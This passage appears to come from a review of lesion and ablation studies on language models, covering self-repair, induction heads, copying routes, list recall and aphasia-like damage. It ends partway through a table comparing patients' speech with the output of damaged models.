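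Parts of a language model can also compensate for one another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the score that the model converts into a probability. Among the later layers, another attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. These effects were strongest when the replaced output belonged to a middle layer, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score.

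McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to show why this makes ablation hard to interpret. In both, a component adds *x* to the output. In the erasure circuit, a later component cancels this by adding −*x*, so the output is always zero. In the self-repair circuit, a later component adds nothing while the original works but supplies *x* when it fails, so the output is always *x*. Ablating the original component changes neither circuit's output, even though that component was producing the output in the self-repair circuit and had no net effect in the erasure circuit.

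Self-repair of this kind is consistent with the assumption that damage adds no new components, because the later layer was already in the model. But that layer now does something it did not do in the intact run, so an ablation score describes the damaged model with this compensation included.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, ablating the head would reduce the logit by exactly that amount. They define

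self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. They noticed no self-repair of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, but they call this observation anecdotal.

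Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and the unchanged outputs of the other components have a larger effect on the logits. No other component has taken over the head's function in this case. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

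Another part of the measured self-repair comes from erasure. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron adds −0.7*x* in response, for a net contribution of 0.3*x*. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's −0.7*x*, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the formula counts the 0.7*x* difference as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation in this way, though the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

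### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. When they asked four models whether statements were true or false, they found one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Single units can evidently matter a great deal even in large models, so size alone does not protect against the problem Bullinaria and Chater found in small networks.

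Ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on in an emergency from one that always responds in proportion to its input, because it compares only two states, normal and ablated. Ahmad and colleagues therefore turned the core neurons' signal down gradually. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the signals for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the signal for the opposite version. A component that switched on would stay level and then start to rise. Instead, most of the later components they tested followed a straight line:

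contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ is the component's fixed response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if γ is negative. For example, a counterweight with the invented values own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in the intact model, which opposes the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5, which supports the verdict. The component follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only these two states would think that a backup had switched on.

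Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three signal strengths and used them to predict the contributions they had held back at intermediate strengths. The median error was 9 per cent of each component's range. They obtained a similar result in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

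If this is right, the assumption that damage only subtracts only partly holds. The rest of the model follows the same rules as before, so nothing reorganises. But an ablation removes both a component's contribution and the opposing effects it triggered, and the drop in performance measures only the difference between them. The main evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs were associated with words for truth or falsehood. It remains unclear how much of self-repair works this way in other tasks.

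A later result suggests that release is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M. Heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so, as the counterweight account predicts, but the net contribution of a set of backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce that growth, so the backup heads were not just reacting to the loss of a direct input.

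Compensation by later components can create a false dissociation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit in both task A and task B. If later components add back 0.4 in A but only 0.1 in B when the head is ablated, the logit falls by 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B. The head looks specialised for B, although it contributed equally to both tasks. The experimenter can check for this by holding later components at their normal values during the ablation, or by also ablating the components that compensate.

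Backup heads are easier to find by measuring how much each head's importance grows once the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how much ablating each one mattered in the intact model. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. When the ranking instead used the growth in each head's importance after the main heads were removed, the figure was 94 per cent.

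### Correcting for random damage

An experimenter who chooses a lesion also has to show that the choice mattered. Any lesion of the same size might hurt task A more than task B, simply because A is more fragile. The standard control is to remove the same number of components at random, many times, and subtract the average effect:

selectivity for A = (A drop, targeted − A drop, random) − (B drop, targeted − B drop, random)

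Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on both tasks before 20 of its heads are ablated, with these invented results:

| Lesion of 20 heads | Drop on A | Drop on B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50 points | 10 points |
| Random (average) | 20 points | 5 points |

Selectivity is (50 − 20) − (10 − 5) = 25 points. The uncorrected gap between the tasks was 40 points, but random lesions of this size produce an average gap of 15 points. The spread of those gaps also matters. If only 3 in 1,000 random lesions produce a gap of 40 points or more, the result is unlikely to be one of the chance extremes that Juola and Plunkett described, provided that the experimenter selected the heads using different test items.

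Random heads should also come from the same layers as the targeted ones, because damage concentrated in one critical layer could have a large effect no matter which heads were damaged. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) addresses this risk by spreading the targeted lesion proportionally across layers.

However, lesions of the same size can differ in severity. If a random lesion leaves 0.7 of the single resource and a targeted lesion of the same size leaves 0.3, selectivity for A is (90 − 10) − (70 − 30) = 40 points, even though the tasks have no separate components. To detect this, the experimenter can enlarge the random lesions until they impair B as much as the targeted lesion does, then compare the damage to A. With a single resource, any lesion that reduces B to 30 per cent also reduces A to 10 per cent,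 so the apparent selectivity disappears.

Studies that imitate the language disorders of brain-damaged patients show how much the control can change a conclusion. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), one targeted lesion cut the average length of a model's answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions of equal size left it at 27.3. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) also found targeted lesions more harmful than random ones, but greater overall harm does not by itself show that the damage was selective. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing random units reproduced patients' overall error patterns just as well as disturbing units selected by a separate test. The resemblance to patients was therefore no evidence that the selected units had a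 special role.

A double dissociation needs two lesions, each selective for a different task. Comparing the lesions' overlap with chance helps show whether they involve different components. Two random lesions of sizes *L*₁ and *L*₂ in a model with *N* heads share *L*₁ × *L*₂ / *N* heads on average, so lesions of 30 and 40 heads out of 400 should share about 3. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to lesions that imitate different forms of aphasia. Lesions for aphasia in general and lesions for one specific form, Broca's aphasia, shared 236 heads over 15 pairs, compared with the 98 expected by chance.

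## Lesion experiments on copying and list recall

Copying is a good test case for these criteria because researchers already know a lot about the attention heads involved. Suppose a prompt contains the unrelated words "light cat table water" and later repeats "light cat". Nothing in ordinary English makes "table" a likely next word, but a model can predict it using induction heads, which find the earlier "cat" and copy the word that followed it.

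### How an induction head copies a sequence

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe two circuits that copy in this way in small transformers. The first has three steps:

1. At each position, a head in an early layer adds information about the previous word. The state at "table" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer forms a query for positions that follow "cat". The key at "table" matches.
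3. The later head, which is the induction head, attends to "table" and raises its logit, so the model predicts "table".

In the second circuit, the early head operates at the second "cat" instead. It attends to the first "cat" and copies that token's position to the second, and the induction head then attends to the position right after the first "cat". The induction head attends to "table" in both circuits, so neither its attention nor the model's answer shows which circuit produced the copy.

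Researchers identify induction heads by repeating a list of *N* random tokens and measuring the induction score, which Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define as

*I* = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), summed from *i* = *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. If the four words above appear twice, *N* is 4 and the second "cat" is at position 6. The formula uses the attention weight from there to position 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, the first "table". A head that always puts all its attention on the right word scores 1.

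A high score shows where a head attends, but not how much the model depends on that head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablating the top-scoring head in small models. This hurt copying reliably more than ablating random heads did in three models, but not in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the feed-forward step in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The score can also miss components that matter. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five identified induction heads accounted for only 60.8 per cent of a model's gain from copying. Ablating the larger group of components they belonged to removed nearly all of the gain, although the other members had little effect individually.

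### Two routes for reading and copying

Psychologists distinguish two routes by which people read aloud. The sublexical route converts letters into sounds piece by piece, so it works for invented words. The lexical route recognises a familiar word as a whole and gives access to its meaning. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". People with this condition, deep dyslexia, can still reach a word's meaning but have lost the sublexical route. People with the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, have to sound words out to read them.

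*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models have two similar routes for copying, with tokens in place of letters. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-copying head would copy only the next token, "w", whereas a concept-copying head would copy the whole word.

They used activation patching to find both kinds of head. The first prompt contained a sequence twice, with the second copy incomplete. The second prompt had a different first half, so there was nothing to copy. They patched the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second, at the position just before the word or token to be copied. The token-copying score is the average rise in the probability of the next token when the sequence is random. The concept-copying score is the average rise in the probability of the token after next,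 such as "ax", when the sequence ends in a real name or phrase.

Feucht and colleagues used random tokens to test whether heads with high concept-copying scores would carry any run of tokens, meaningful or not. The largest rise for the token after next was at most a third of its size with meaningful text. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The token heads and concept heads also attended to different places. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", where the model has read the whole word.

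Feucht and colleagues then tested lesions on lists of ten words. After each list came a second one that repeated, translated or otherwise converted the words, and the model had to supply the last item. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over ordinary text. These were the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
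|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Impaired | Spared |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Spared | Impaired |
| Copying English words | Spared | Spared |
| Changing to capitals | Spared | Spared |

The models can still copy English after either lesion because the remaining route can do it. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads ablated. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent single line. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, but most of the paraphrasing affected whole phrases, while patients typically replace single words.

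### Does this count as a double dissociation?

In Llama-2-7B, nonsense copying is worse after the token lesion than after the concept lesion, and translation is worse after the concept lesion than after the token lesion. The result therefore also passes Shallice's comparison of the two lesions on each task, and a single resource that helps both tasks cannot explain it. Feucht and colleagues selected the heads with different prompts from the ones they used to test the lesions, so the result is unlikely to come from choosing heads that happened to fit the test prompts.

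A patching experiment counts against the possibility that the two lesions pushed a single setting, ranging from exact to loose copying, in opposite directions. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese for "child", so the concept heads must carry the meaning of a particular word, which a general setting for exactness could not do.

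Ablating function-vector heads, which carry information about the prompt's task, also impairs translation. From the lesions alone, a researcher might have assigned both sets of heads to one translation mechanism, but patching separated their functions. When function-vector heads were patched from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the output language changed to English and the meaning stayed the same.

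The main weakness is that Feucht and colleagues do not report lesioning random heads from the same layers. This control matters because the concept heads are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers.

The dissociation is also less clear in two of the other models. Ablating concept heads in OLMo-2-7B impaired the semantic tasks and, less severely, nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the routes may be partly fused because Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same.

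Later work suggests that the distinction extends beyond word lists. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences about a technician called "they" and a customer called "she", then asked for the technician's pronoun. Retrieving the technician's pronoun depended on a concept-level route in a few places, whereas repeating the most recent pronoun depended on a token-level route spread more widely. The two routes competed, so a model could repeat the most recent pronoun instead of giving the technician's. If the token-level route is generally this spread out, ablating a few top-ranked heads may leave much of it working.

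The concept route can apparently develop without a strong token route. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that concept heads still formed in models whose training discouraged verbatim copying.

### Free recall, serial recall and lag

Psychologists have also studied how people reproduce whole lists. In serial recall, participants must repeat the items in their original order. In free recall they may use any order, so the order they choose is evidence about how one memory leads to the next.

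The usual measure is the conditional response probability by lag, where lag is the distance in the original list from one recalled item to the next. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, define it as

probability at a given lag = transitions made at that lag / transitions possible at that lag

Suppose someone studies "boat, lamp, fish, rope, sand" and recalls "fish, rope, lamp, sand". The transitions have lags of +1, −2 and +3. A lag of +1 was possible after "fish" and "rope", but not after "lamp", because the person had already recalled "fish". The person made one of the two possible +1 transitions, so the probability at +1 is 1/2.

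Averaged over many lists, people's transitions are most likely at +1, followed by −1, +2, −2 and +3. The probability falls off gradually in both directions, and people are more likely to move forward than backward.

The context maintenance and retrieval model, a leading theory of free recall, explains this with a mental context that changes slowly as the person studies the list. In a simple version, each word updates the context as follows:

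new context = ρ × old context + β × current word, where ρ = √(1 − β²)

If β is 0.7, the last four words, from latest to earliest, have weights of about 0.70, 0.50, 0.36 and 0.25 in the context. Recalling a word brings back a similar context, which is a good cue for words studied near it. Forward moves are more likely because the recalled word became part of the context for later words but not for earlier ones. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, so each word cues only the next word.

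### Attention that resembles human recall

Ji-An and colleagues found a similar curve inside GPT-2 Small. They showed it 100 common words in random order, then the same list again. For each attention head, they averaged the scores from words in the second copy to positions up to five places before or after the same word in the first. Induction heads had higher scores for words near the matching word than for distant ones, and for words after it than for words before it.

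They then fitted the psychological model to these curves. Across 12 language models, the average misfit for the top 20 induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. They also showed that the psychological model's equations have much the same structure as the second induction circuit described above, except that they use the mental context in place of a position. But the psychological model also fitted a head that attended mainly to the repeated word itself, so a good fit does not show that a head copies the next word.

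To test whether these heads matter, Ji-An and colleagues ablated the 10 per cent with the best fit and measured how much the models still benefited from earlier text when predicting later text. Most models lost more of this benefit than when the same number of randomly chosen heads was ablated. Ji-An and colleagues caution that other heads may have compensated, and that the ablated heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their human-like curves. The experiment also measured prediction in general rather than list recall, so it did not test the behaviour that the psychological model explains.

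### One repeated word among 500

Bajaj and colleagues looked for the curve in the models' answers. They gave each model 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word just past the middle of the list. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the other words coming next, and averaged over 5,000 random orders so that associations between words such as "blue" and "sky" would cancel out. They tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

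Five of the eight models showed a clear peak at lag +1. The base version of Mistral mostly repeated the cue word instead, and the curves for both versions of Llama were nearly flat. No model showed the gradual curve around the repeated word that humans show.

Bajaj and colleagues then ablated up to 300 heads, starting with the highest induction scores, and compared the results with random lesions. These are the probabilities at lag +1, in per cent:

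| Model | Before* | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Mistral, base | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, base | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Gemma, base | 7.13 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.37 | 1.42 | 6.87 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

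*For the instruction-tuned models, this is the value with one random head ablated.

Ablating induction heads greatly reduced the peak in the five models that had one, which fits the proposed mechanism well. But the probabilities were small even before ablation, because one repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat.

Random lesions raised the probability at +1 in every model except base Gemma, and raised it about ninefold in base Llama. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the ablated heads normally lower the probability of the next word in the list, which would fit the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. The control may also exaggerate the difference between random and induction lesions, because Bajaj and colleagues chose the "random" heads only from those ranked below the top 300 by induction score. In base Gemma, ablating 100 random heads did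 nearly as much damage as ablating 100 induction heads, although the difference was clearer with 30 to 50 heads.

The induction scores call for caution because they average between 0.26 and 0.54 over all the heads in a model and vary little between heads. By the formula, a typical Mistral head would be placing about half its attention on one word out of more than a thousand. By contrast, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted only 13 to 15 heads with scores above 0.3 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. The ranking may still be useful, but such similar scores distinguish induction heads poorly from the rest. The random lesions also call for caution. For three of the four base models, the results for 150 and 250 random heads are identical to five decimal places, as are those for 200 and 300. Independent lesions would almost never produce such matches, so the largest lesions add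 little evidence.

### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues also gave models an explicit serial-recall task. Each list had 14 different letters, and examples in the prompt showed that the model should reproduce the list in order. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. For the others, the table gives the probability of moving to the next letter in the list:

| Model | No lesion | 50 induction heads ablated | 50 random heads ablated |
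|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Llama recalls lists almost perfectly, and ablating its induction heads impairs this recall. The model evidently has a mechanism for moving from one item to the next that the single repeated word in the first test did not engage. Llama's flat curve in that test is therefore not enough to conclude that the mechanism is absent.

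Induction lesions did not always do more damage than random lesions of the same size. With 100 heads ablated, the instruction-tuned Qwen scored 0.25 after the induction lesion and 0.00 after the random one. Lesions this large probably damage too much of the model to show what particular heads do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer contrast on artificial sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. The accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance.

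These results show that induction heads matter more for ordered recall than other heads do, but they do not show a dissociation between two abilities, because Bajaj and colleagues did not test a task that the induction lesion should have left unaffected. Feucht and colleagues tested such a task but did not use random lesions. A study that combined the two designs would give stronger evidence than either.

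### Why the model's peak is sharper than the human curve

Ji-An and colleagues found a gradual curve in raw attention scores, while Bajaj and colleagues found a single peak in a different measure. A model exponentiates attention scores before using them as weights, which magnifies the differences between them. If a head's only scores were 8 at lag +1, 5 at +2 and 4 at −1, the weights would be about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A head can therefore have a human-like curve in its scores and still copy almost only the next word.

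The tasks also differ. People in free recall may continue with any word they remember, whereas a language model has to predict what comes next, and after a repeated word the best guess is usually the word that followed it before. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Salvatore and colleagues found consecutive recall even in small language models trained from scratch to recall 64-word lists in any order, with shuffled lists as the correct answers. The models recalled nearly every word but still tended to start at the beginning and continue in order.

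The human curve is probably broader partly because people forget, even if people and models both find the next item by matching the current one to its earlier context. A person who has forgotten the next word can use the surrounding context to reach another one nearby, and Ji-An and colleagues cite an analysis in which recall that produces a gradual curve is the best strategy when memory is unreliable. Among people, the best performers who started from the beginning of the list had sharper curves than the rest. A cue that also retrieves nearby words is much less useful to a model with the whole list in its prompt.

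## Lesion experiments on language abilities

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, which means getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain separates the two, with one network of regions handling both grammar and word meaning but not arithmetic, music or computer code. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might have better functional abilities if they had a similar division, which could arise in training without anyone building it in.

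In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. If it exists, the circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from those for functional tasks.

### Circuits for ten tasks

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are" | Recipients: if Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives away a bottle of water, the recipient is Bob |
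| Pronouns: "Maria said that" needs "she" | Object tracking: which object is in Box F |
| Choosing correctly between "never" and "ever" | Colours: which colour the textbook on the table is |
| Categories: a rose is a type of flower | Dates: a war that began in 1842 ended later than 1842 |
| Plurals of invented words: one "trult", two "trults" | Capitals: the capital of France is Paris |

Hanna and colleagues paired each prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer. For example, "The key on the cabinet" needs "is". They defined a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads, feed-forward layers, the input and the output. To test one, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it had on the altered prompt. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the model should still prefer "are". Their measure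 of success is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered prompt) / (full model's score − score on altered prompt)

For verb agreement, the score is the probability of correct verbs minus the probability of incorrect ones. If the scores were 0.8 for the full model, −0.7 on the altered prompt and 0.6 for the circuit, faithfulness would be (0.6 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.87. Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the score and kept only as many of the top-ranked ones as they needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for colours 3 per cent.

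They then compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs another task. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit |

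Circuits for two formal tasks overlapped hardly more than circuits for a formal and a functional task, so overlap gives little sign of a division between formal and functional abilities. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. However, when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by cross-task faithfulness, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

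The functional prompts were in English, so their circuits might have included components that process grammar. To check, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks with no sentences, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones. Much of what all the circuits shared was a chain of feed-forward layers running the whole depth of the model. Excluding this chain reduced the size of the circuits by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

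### How one experiment gives two answers

Overlap counts every connection equally, whereas cross-task faithfulness depends on what the connections do. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, for an overlap of 20 / 180, or 0.11. The first circuit may perform the second task well if those 20 connections account for most of the performance on that task, but it will fail if they contribute little. Overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. Even if the verb-agreement circuit lay entirely inside the circuit for colours, their overlap could be only about 0.71 / 3, or 0.24.

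Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity because it reflects causal importance. But it can overstate similarity when a circuit scores well because it leaves out components that oppose the right answer. It can also understate similarity, since a circuit that lacks one essential link can score close to zero even if it shares everything else with the other task's circuit.

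The result supports a weak version of the hypothesis. Formal circuits do better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, but they typically recover only about a tenth of the full model's performance (median 0.11). A single grammar system serving all five tasks should recover much more. The choice of tasks may also have shaped the clusters. "Roses are flowers" is arguably as much a fact about the world as "Paris is a capital", and three of the functional tasks, but none of the formal ones, require picking one item from several in the prompt.

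Hanna and colleagues also explain why they did not simply lesion the "language neurons" that Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had identified. Those were the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and setting them to zero harmed the model's performance. But some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a search for large differences tends to find them. Disturbing these high-valued neurons can be disastrous for a model whether or not they are specific to language.

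### Lesions chosen to imitate aphasia

Other researchers have taken their categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases, often without function words such as "the", but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, use wrong words and understand speech poorly. If lesions to different parts of a model produced these two patterns, it would suggest the model separates grammar from meaning.

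In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran lesion experiments on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers damaged the experts whose loss most reduced scores on a grammar test or on a test of sentence meaning. They reported that the grammar lesions produced text resembling the speech of people with Broca's aphasia, while the meaning lesions produced text resembling that of people with Wernicke's aphasia. Retraining the undamaged experts restored some of the lost ability.

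The same group published *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* in January 2026. They trained copies of OLMoE and OLMo, a similar model without experts, on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia. They ranked the units that contributed most to this training, then overwrote up to 2 per cent of them in the original models with random values. They tested the damaged models on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test on which a score below 93.8 out of 100 counts as aphasia.

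The scores fell steadily as the lesions grew. But a single total score measures how severe an impairment is, not which type it is, and in OLMo the curves for Broca and Wernicke lesions converged. In OLMoE the Wernicke lesions did more damage, which could simply mean that they were more severe. Most of the evidence for distinct types comes from replies to the question "How are you today?", to which OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes". A separate classifier found the intended type in 80 to 95 per cent of outputs, but these came from copies of the models trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. This confirms that those copies had learned to imitate patients, but it doesn't show that damage makes a model speak that way.

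In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared models with patients' brain scans instead of diagnoses. Using data from about 200 stroke patients for each of two tasks, naming pictures and completing sentences, they fitted equations that predict the location of brain damage from a person's mix of errors. They then disturbed the layers of a vision-language model and used the equations to predict brain damage from its errors. They compared the predicted damage with the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was better than chance in 67 per cent of naming conditions and 68 per cent of sentence conditions.

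This shows that a disturbed model can make a mix of errors that some patients also make. The brain scans add less evidence than they seem to, because the equations use only the errors, so a list of error rates copied from a patient would also yield a realistic brain lesion. Fridriksson and colleagues say that such a match does not imply that models and brains work by the same mechanism.

### Recording every symptom

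*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (May 2026) damaged each part of five models in turn and recorded whatever symptoms appeared, instead of looking for particular types of aphasia. The models had about one billion parameters each and came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights to zero in one of seven matrices in a single layer. These were the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and the gate, up and down matrices of the feed-forward step.

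The lesioned models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which cover free writing, understanding words, understanding sentences and repetition. One prompt asks for a happy childhood memory, and another asks whether you cut grass with an axe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, marked 21 symptoms as present or absent in each of 112,426 outputs. One lesioned model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over, and another called an object used for cutting a "kneec".

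Attention and feed-forward lesions caused similar amounts of damage, with at least one symptom in 56.8 and 59.4 per cent of outputs. To compare the kinds of symptom, the researchers matched lesions by model, layer and severity and computed

distance = √(sum over all symptoms of (feed-forward rate − attention rate)²)

The distance between feed-forward and attention lesions was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesions removed whole matrices. It remained after the researchers matched lesions by output length or number of symptoms, so the two kinds of lesion differed in more than severity. Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into groups of three and four, separating feed-forward from attention matrices gave the largest distance.

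The difference between attention and feed-forward lesions is nevertheless small. It is about as large as the change from one level of severity to the next. A classifier given the symptoms of a single lesion in a model it had not seen identified the type of lesion correctly only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The clearest difference was that feed-forward lesions made the meaning unclear more often, by 2.7 points. The researchers also associate attention lesions with fluency problems, but in the matched comparison, false starts, a fluency symptom, were more common after feed-forward lesions.

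Depth mattered more, and lesions beyond about 70 per cent of the way through a model had almost no effect. Grammatical symptoms such as missing function words peaked after damage to the earliest layers, and several symptoms of disturbed meaning peaked in the first half. Sound-like errors and hesitations peaked at around 60 per cent. The researchers tentatively suggest that later layers handle the mechanics of putting content into text. However, they scaled each symptom to its own minimum and maximum, so even a rare symptom has a peak. Sound-like errors, for example, appeared in only about 0.2 per cent of outputs. Invented words peaked after early damage in this study, but after late damage in a picture-naming study that *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* summarises.

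Larger models were harder to impair. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, damage to an early gate matrix lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on a grammar test and 30 points on a meaning test, while damage to the key and up matrices had little effect. In a 7-billion-parameter version, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but when the researchers removed a quarter of the gate weights in several layers, 41 per cent of outputs contained repetition loops, compared with 2 per cent after the same damage to key matrices. This result supports a difference between gate and key matrices, but it does not reproduce the full pattern of symptoms found in the small models.

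### Patients, damaged models and intact models

The researchers also had Gemini score 6,000 samples of speech from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia. The table covers only storytelling by people and free writing by models, which are the most comparable tasks. For each category of symptoms, it gives the percentage of texts that show a symptom, averaged over the symptoms in that category.

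| Category of symptom | Human narratives | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
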